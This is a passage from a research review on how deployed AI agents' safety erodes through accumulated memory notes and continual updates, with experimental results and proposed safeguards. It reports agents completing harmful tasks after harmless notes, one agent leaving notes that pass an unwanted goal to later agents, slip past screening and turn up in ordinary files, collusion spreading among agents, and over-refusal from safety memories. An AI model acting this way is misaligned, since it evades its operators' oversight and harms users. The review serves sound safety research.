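Long prompts can disturb a model whatever they contain. As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and padded the general instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table gives the ASR for agents with growing memories, using BrowserART for the web:

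| Model | Household: before | With notes | Padding only | Web: before | With notes | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% | 65% | 79% | 68% |

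With padding alone, the rates stayed close to their starting levels, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase. In the household, agents that read seven or nine notes at a time consistently did worse than agents that read one or three, even though every note was harmless.

One web agent, based on Qwen3-32B, continued for more than 800 steps. Its ASR on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%, a difference of about 20 of the 657 tasks, and never returned to the initial level. The run is good evidence that the agent did not recover on its own, but weaker evidence that it was still getting worse at the end.

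Annotators then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, generic procedures for completing tasks were the main cause in half the cases. In another 45%, the note described a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In the rest, the notes had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, so it completed a harmful task that it would previously have failed.

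These formatting cases made up 5% for GPT-4o on web tasks but 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks. Some of the agents' original safety therefore came from incompetence, and part of the rise in ASR came from agents getting better at their tasks.

### Why unchanged weights produce different conduct

A model's weights determine how likely each answer is given the whole prompt. Before release, evaluators measured how likely the model was to refuse a request with no retrieved notes in the prompt. Once the agent has stored memories, the prompt also contains the notes retrieved for that request, so the probability of refusal can change even if the weights stay the same.

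Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are 3 for a borderline request (a 95% refusal rate) and 7 for a blatantly harmful one (99.9%). If each note about completing a task lowers the log-odds by 1, three notes cut the refusal rate to 50% for the borderline request but only to 98% for the blatantly harmful one. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in the ratings experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unsafely in every customer service case but refused to advise someone who wanted to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, despite memories of risky investments that had paid off.

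Notes about work push an agent toward proceeding because they describe how to do a task and rarely when to stop. An agent that has only had harmless tasks has no justified refusals to record. The usual rule for storing notes makes this worse. As Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAME*, existing systems typically keep a strategy if its task score passes a threshold, regardless of how the agent earned it.

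Even notes about a user's personality can affect the wrong task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user who was, for example, thrifty or impatient, then assigned tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. The agents still chose worse settings for their tools, at rates between 0.38 and 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The equivalent failure in parameter isolation would be leaving one task's add-on active during another task.

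The damage varies with the kind of task. Cheng and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks in tool use, science, mathematics and code, and tested them on safety, privacy, truthfulness and related qualities. With a standard memory system called ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2's score fell from 75.8% to 58.1% after tool-use tasks, but by less than two points after any of the other three. Qwen3-32B lost the most after code and little after tool use. Under another memory system, GPT-5.2's score rose by nearly seven points after science tasks. Harmless experience therefore does not always weaken an agent's values, and results from one model do not reliably predict results from another.

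An evaluator who tested any of these agents with an empty memory store would measure perfect stability, because the weights don't change. The tests have to load the agent's current memories and let the retrieval software choose notes as it does in normal use.

### How this differs from damage to the weights

Stored memories make other behaviour more likely but leave the agent's old behaviour available, whereas interference between weights damages the old behaviour itself.

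Shao and colleagues also tracked models that invent their own coding problems and train on the solutions. Safety in these models declined gradually over 200 training steps, while the refund agent changed within ten rounds because of a single incident. Training is not always slower, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most refusals within a few steps.

The clearest difference is that emptying the memory store restores the agent exactly as it was released, whereas retraining a model whose weights have changed may not. In one of the self-trained models, the share of safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, and training it on 1,000 pairs of safety examples then raised the share only to 62.75%.

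However, emptying the store also discards everything useful the agent has learned, which for SE-Agent was a gain of 14 points. An operator would prefer to delete only the note at fault. *DriftGuard* describes a way to estimate how much each retrieved note contributed to a change in behavior, which could work well for a case like the refund rule. It would help less with memories like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where no single note was harmful and the damage grew with the number of notes.

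A memory store can also lose information. Software often condenses old notes to save space, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing gradually distorts them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if summarizing drops a safety-critical note, the agent has no record that the constraint existed, and only someone outside can restore it. Storing an agent's values as notes would therefore create a new way to lose them. It may still be worth doing, because explicit long-term goals in memory can keep an agent from drifting from its objective during long tasks, according to *From Storage to Experience* (2026).

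### Warnings, filters and stored refusals

Because notes are plain text, an operator can read, filter and delete them, but the measured benefits so far are partial.

The simplest measure is to warn agents about their memories. Shao and colleagues told agents to use memories only as reference and to decide independently. SE-Agent's ASR fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss of coding performance. In the ratings cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both agents remained far less safe than they had been without memories.

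Cheng and colleagues compared three other measures. One adds safety reflections when the agent writes its notes. Another puts a safety guard around the agent's output. The third is their own system, TAME, in which an evaluator rates how much each note contributed to a result and attaches a warning about its risks. These are GPT-5.2's scores on the mixed test, before and after each kind of work:

| Work | Plain memory | Safety reflections | Guard | TAME |
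|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81.3 → 79.8 | 81.3 → 74.3 | 77.4 → 76.3 | 81.7 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 69.0 → 67.3 | 69.0 → 68.3 | 69.3 → 67.9 | 70.4 → 71.1 |
| Tool use | 75.8 → 58.1 | 75.8 → 66.5 | 73.5 → 73.5 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
| Code | 84.6 → 84.4 | 84.6 → 83.6 | 82.9 → 84.7 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

The guard and TAME prevented most of the loss after tool use, but the guard also lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 87.9% to 78.4%. Safety reflections improved results after tool use but worsened them after science tasks. TAME's warnings probably contributed little to its success, because removing them lowered its scores after science tasks by at most 0.7 points.

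Correcting an agent's notes may work better than adding warnings. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that agents were safer when they could revise their memories and look up outside information than when they only received safety instructions.

Storing refusals is the closest equivalent to replay. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to a GPT-4o web agent's workload. When the resulting notes described only successful completions, the attack success rate kept rising. Notes about refusals kept it down, even when mixed with notes about completions, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

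*Membrane* (2026) traces this over-refusal to safety memories that record only harmful cases, so it stores a similar harmless case with each one. The idea is sensible, but Mistral still refused too much after training on a replay buffer that included harmless examples resembling harmful ones.

Filtering has to catch notes that look like ordinary advice. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, used prompts to give one agent an unwanted goal that it could not yet act on. In 58% of runs, that agent left a note, and a later agent that had not received those prompts carried out the goal. Having another model screen each note lowered the rate to 27%. Screening was less effective when the goal was undesirable in context but not plainly harmful, because such notes can look like normal policies or lessons.

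When the researchers removed the memory tool, some agents left notes in ordinary files, so an operator has to watch every place where text survives between sessions. Text is also easy to copy, so one bad lesson can reach every agent that shares a store without the training run a weight update would need. Upgrading the model does not remove the lesson, because the new model reads the old notes. In Das and colleagues' tests, some models carried out an unwanted goal more often when another model had written the note than when they had written it themselves.

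## What many small updates add up to

Most forgetting experiments follow a model through one to three later tasks. An agent that updated its weights every five hours, as Cursor's coding model does, would go through about 1,750 updates a year. Over that many updates, how the damage accumulates matters more than how much a typical update causes.

### Learning without task boundaries

Several retention methods depend on knowing when a task has ended. At that point, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) computes how important each weight is and saves the current weights as the point to return to. Guo, Wu and Yiu's system protected a model's safety while it was trained on medicine, law and code. After each subject, the system re-estimated which directions mattered for safety. Without this step, the final safety score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. An agent that spends its day on debugging, email and research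 never finishes a subject, so its operator has to pick an arbitrary interval between estimates. Each estimate took about 12 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is practical every five hours but not every few minutes.

Replay does not need task boundaries, but a store of fixed size has to cover each new kind of work the agent takes on. Suppose it holds 500 examples of honest conduct, 100 for each of five kinds of work. Once the agent does 50 kinds, the store has room for only ten examples of each. The operator also has to find examples for the 45 new kinds, because the original training did not include them. If the agent writes them itself after a year of drift, replaying them will preserve its drifted conduct.

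### Anchoring to the original model or to the latest one

A penalty on change measures how far a model has moved from an earlier version. The original model and the latest one are the same during the first update after release, but they may behave very differently a thousand updates later.

Researchers who run long reinforcement learning often use a recent snapshot of the model as the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate training and shrank the updates, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for these resets. A penalty tied to the base model must be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty does not stop the model from losing good answers it could once give. Resetting the reference preserves those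 answers and lets the model keep improving, as long as each round of training solves its optimization problem accurately enough.

The same choice removes any limit on total drift. Suppose each update lowers the log-odds that an agent refuses a certain harmful request by 0.2, and the operator accepts any update that moves its answer to that request by less than 0.01 nats from the previous version:

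| Updates | Refusal rate | KL divergence from previous version | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| 46 | 1% | 0.0002 | 4.5 |

Every update passes easily. Even the divergences of all 46 updates add up to only about 0.1 nats, because the divergence of a small update grows with the square of its size. Smaller, more frequent updates would lower the sum further. A limit of 0.05 nats on divergence from the original model would have blocked the eleventh update, when the refusal rate was still 93%.

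*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical reinforcement learning lessons, recommends keeping the base model as the reference, increasing the penalty for moving away from it, and stopping training earlier. It warns that refreshing the reference weakens this constraint. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why the advice differs. A fixed reference protects abilities the original model already had better than those it learns later. On coding, where the original model already found most solutions, a stronger penalty preserved them. On mathematics, the penalty limited what the model learned and retained less than replaying the model's successful attempts did.

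Trained-in values resemble the coding case, because the original model already has them, while skills learned on the job resemble the mathematics case. An operator could therefore anchor the model's answers on value-related prompts to the tested version, and anchor all other answers to the latest version. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a similar combination for image models, with one penalty tied to a moving reference and another to the original model. If developers later corrected a value, they would have to change the fixed anchor too.

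*Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) considers a third reference, the past model that performed best on each old task. Using this reference would prevent gradual decline, because a worse model never replaces a better one as the reference. But someone has to define "best", and if the score counts only refusals, the reference would move towards the version of the agent that refused most often.

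The direction of the penalty also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual form penalizes a model for giving answers the reference model would rarely give, but not for losing good answers the reference often gave. Guo, Wu and Yiu used the opposite direction on safety prompts and scored 1.8 points higher. Their penalty compares each model with the previous version, while their alarm compares its refusal rate with the original model's. The alarm therefore limits only the decline in refusals. If it kept refusals within 5% of their original rate, that decline accounts for less than two of the ten points the safety score lost over five subjects. The rest would have come from truthfulness and bias, which the alarm did not test.

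### One per cent at a time

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its remaining safety compliance with each generation would have about 60% left after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰). Half would be gone after 69 generations, which an agent updated every five hours would reach in about two weeks. Tests could easily miss each 1% loss, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests will usually score anywhere from 92% to 98% by chance on a test of 200.

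The calculation assumes that every update removes the same share of what is left, whatever came before. Guo, Wu and Yiu's five-subject runs allow a rough check. These are the shares of the remaining safety score that each subject removed, calculated from their averages:

| Training | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.3% | 21.5% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
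| 10% safety data mixed in | 9.7% | 10.5% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Full system | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The assumption fits the protected models fairly well. In the unprotected models, the share doubled by the third subject. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the later slowdown to refusals approaching a floor, which the 1% calculation does not include.

Five measurements are too few for a long forecast. If the full system kept losing the same share of its score with each subject, it would score about 29 after 50 subjects. If it lost the same number of points each time, which fits the data about as well, it would reach zero by the 47th. Counting the loss per subject is also arbitrary. Each subject here was 5,000 examples seen three times, and dividing that training into ten updates should not multiply the loss by ten. A loss "per generation" means little unless we know how much the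 agent learned in each one.

Other results contradict the assumption of equal losses. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' tests, a single round of training on 100 harmless examples could make a model comply with more than half of harmful requests. Some tasks partly reverse earlier damage, depending on the order of the tasks. Springer and colleagues' theory also implies that losses within a training run depend on what came before. If damage grew in proportion to the fourth power of training time, the first of ten equal updates would cause one ten-thousandth of the total and the last about a third.

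Whether the updates push in the same direction matters even more. If each of the 46 updates in the refusal example had moved the log-odds by 0.2 up or down at random, the typical net change would be 0.2 × √46, or about 1.4. Refusals would typically end between 96% and 99.7% instead of at 1%. Independent updates are therefore less dangerous than updates from a reward that favours compliance, which pushes every update the same way.

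### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that erosion can look manageable until it crosses a threshold, after which alignment collapses. It cites *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), in which agents learned from a growing record of past choices and rewards in their prompts. Their weights stayed the same, so clearing the record would undo the change in behavior.

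In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly at a cost of 0.2 or with a coding tool at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on simple problems and 5.0 on hard ones. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to use the tool, let it build up experience on simple problems, and tested it on hard ones. This is how often each model used the tool:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
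|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, trained with DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no extra training | 58.6% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |

This decline falls well short of a collapse. The GRPO model lost the most in the first round, and none of the Qwen models had its largest drop between the second and third rounds, where Han and colleagues place the steepest decline. Tool use is also a weak stand-in for a value. Skipping the tool on simple problems was usually sensible. The mistake was carrying that habit over to hard problems, where the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by ten points.

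The evidence for tipping comes mainly from games with several agents. In one, eight agents each chose whether to collude. If the number of colluders reached a set threshold, their capital grew by 20%. Otherwise it shrank by 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had in either case. With a threshold of four, 76.8% of ordinary Qwen agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training. Every agent saw the results before choosing again. Collusion spread when the threshold was two or four and died out when it was six or eight. In one GRPO group with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

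Here the first round can decide the outcome. If the agents chose independently at those rates, four or more would collude in about 98%, 78% and 31% of first rounds, so the training made a cascade less likely but did not rule it out. The sample was small, as the three rates equal 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, which suggests one run of each of the seven games.

Tipping therefore seems most likely when success feeds back into later choices, as it did for the customer service agent that learned to grant refunds. But a score can also drop suddenly while the underlying change is steady. In the refusal example, the first 13 updates lower the refusal rate from 99% to 88%, and the next 20 lower it to 12%, even though each update shifts the log-odds by the same amount. An operator who tracked log-odds would see the trend much earlier than one who waited for the rate to fall.

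### When a network can no longer learn

Networks trained for a very long time can also lose the ability to learn new things, an effect called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because the network may still perform its old tasks well.

Psychologists first showed around 2000 that neural networks can lose their ability to learn as training continues. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this systematically in modern networks. They trained an image network to tell apart one pair of object classes after another, such as cats and houses. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it learned no better than a simple linear model. A network learning to make a simulated ant walk also lost its ability to learn, even when nothing in the ant's environment changed. Its performance improved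 for 3 million steps and then collapsed, and most of its units became nearly inactive.

Two kinds of remedy worked. One keeps the weights small by pulling them towards zero. The other, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. Dohare and colleagues concluded that networks need a continuing source of randomness to keep learning.

Language models show the effect too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, and the decline began later in larger models. They estimated the turn at which it begins as

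T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings that represent tokens. Doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion, it gives about 9 trillion tokens.

These are long extrapolations, and the researchers describe the measured effect as relatively small. Plasticity also declined when they mixed all the languages from the start, so pretraining probably moves a model closer to the decline. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens would be two thirds of the way there before its release.

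An agent's tasks may change more gradually than the tasks in these tests. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less loss of plasticity when they blended each task into the next instead of switching abruptly. They suggest that gradual change lets the weights follow a good solution as it moves, while a sudden switch can trap them in a bad one.

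If an old agent learns more slowly, repairing its values should take more training than it would have taken at release. Values that are only hidden should be the easiest to repair, since restoring them requires less new learning. The agent would struggle most with values it never had, such as proper conduct in a kind of work that appeared after its release. A sudden repair campaign is also the kind of abrupt switch that Liu and Mou found harmful. Operators might raise the learning rate to compensate, at the risk of more forgetting elsewhere. One advantage of slower learning is that the agent should also be slower to learn harmful lessons. None of these studies tested the repair of values, so these predictions are inferences.

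The remedies for lost plasticity could damage values. After an agent spends a year on harmless coding, the units that matter for refusing to help with a poisoning may be among its least used, and continual backpropagation would probably reset them. An operator who used it would need to exercise those units through replay or exempt them from resets.

### Re-testing and rollback

A safety evaluation tests one version of an agent, so its results become less reliable as evidence about the current agent with every update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this decline to a half-life. It proposes limits on drift, logs of what a model has learned, separate components for safety behaviour and for new learning, and evaluation reports that include how long their findings are expected to hold. It also points out that a continuously changing model has no natural boundary between versions,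 so anyone scheduling re-tests has to define one.

The simplest schedule is to test every update before release. Guo, Wu and Yiu's check on 200 harmful requests took 4.8 minutes, less than 2% of a five-hour cycle, and a repair took about five minutes more. Repairs with 100 steps of safety training recovered 1.9 points and those with 200 steps recovered 2.7, but 400 steps added only another 0.2. The check is quick because it covers only refusals. Testing honesty in long simulated jobs would take far longer.

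Testing an update when an agent accepts it can also be a poor way to predict how the update will perform later. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), such tests agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time for agents that revise their own stored lessons. Stricter acceptance let fewer bad updates through but did not make the judgements more accurate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking an update both when the agent accepts it and when the agent uses it, and keeping the full sequence of records, because drift may be visible only across many of them.

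*ETA* (2026) describes a strict version of such a gate for robots. The model can propose a change to its own behaviour but cannot approve it. Separate software checks the change against fixed safety rules, reviews it in isolation, replays the original task and compares results on new tasks. The model writes its proposal without seeing the evaluation results, which makes it harder to tailor the change to the test.

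Engineers outside language modelling already use bounded updates. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a system that blends updated weights partway back towards the old ones and rejects an update that shifts the outputs too far. An updated model that passes this check must outperform the current model in live use before replacing it. If the new model fails badly, the system returns to the last stable version. All these checks use recent versions as their reference, so if applied to an agent's values, they would allow the same gradual change as in the refusal example. The agent's operator would also need to keep the version that evaluators originally tested and compare later versions with it.

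Returning to an earlier version does not always work. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts in simulated robots, and that task performance recovered only partly. The conditions included noisy sensors and slow motors, which restoring old software cannot fix. A language model's weights are easy to restore exactly, but the agent's notes must also be restored to the same date. A rollback discards more useful learning when drift is slower, because the last acceptable version may be months old by the time anyone notices.

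Developers of general-purpose models still avoided much of this problem in January 2026 by releasing frozen versions, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Cursor produces a new version every five hours and checks each one for regressions, but no developer appears to have published how often it re-tests the values of a continually updated model, or what result would make it restore an earlier version. If the users and reward that caused the drift haven't changed, the restored agent will start to drift again with its next update.
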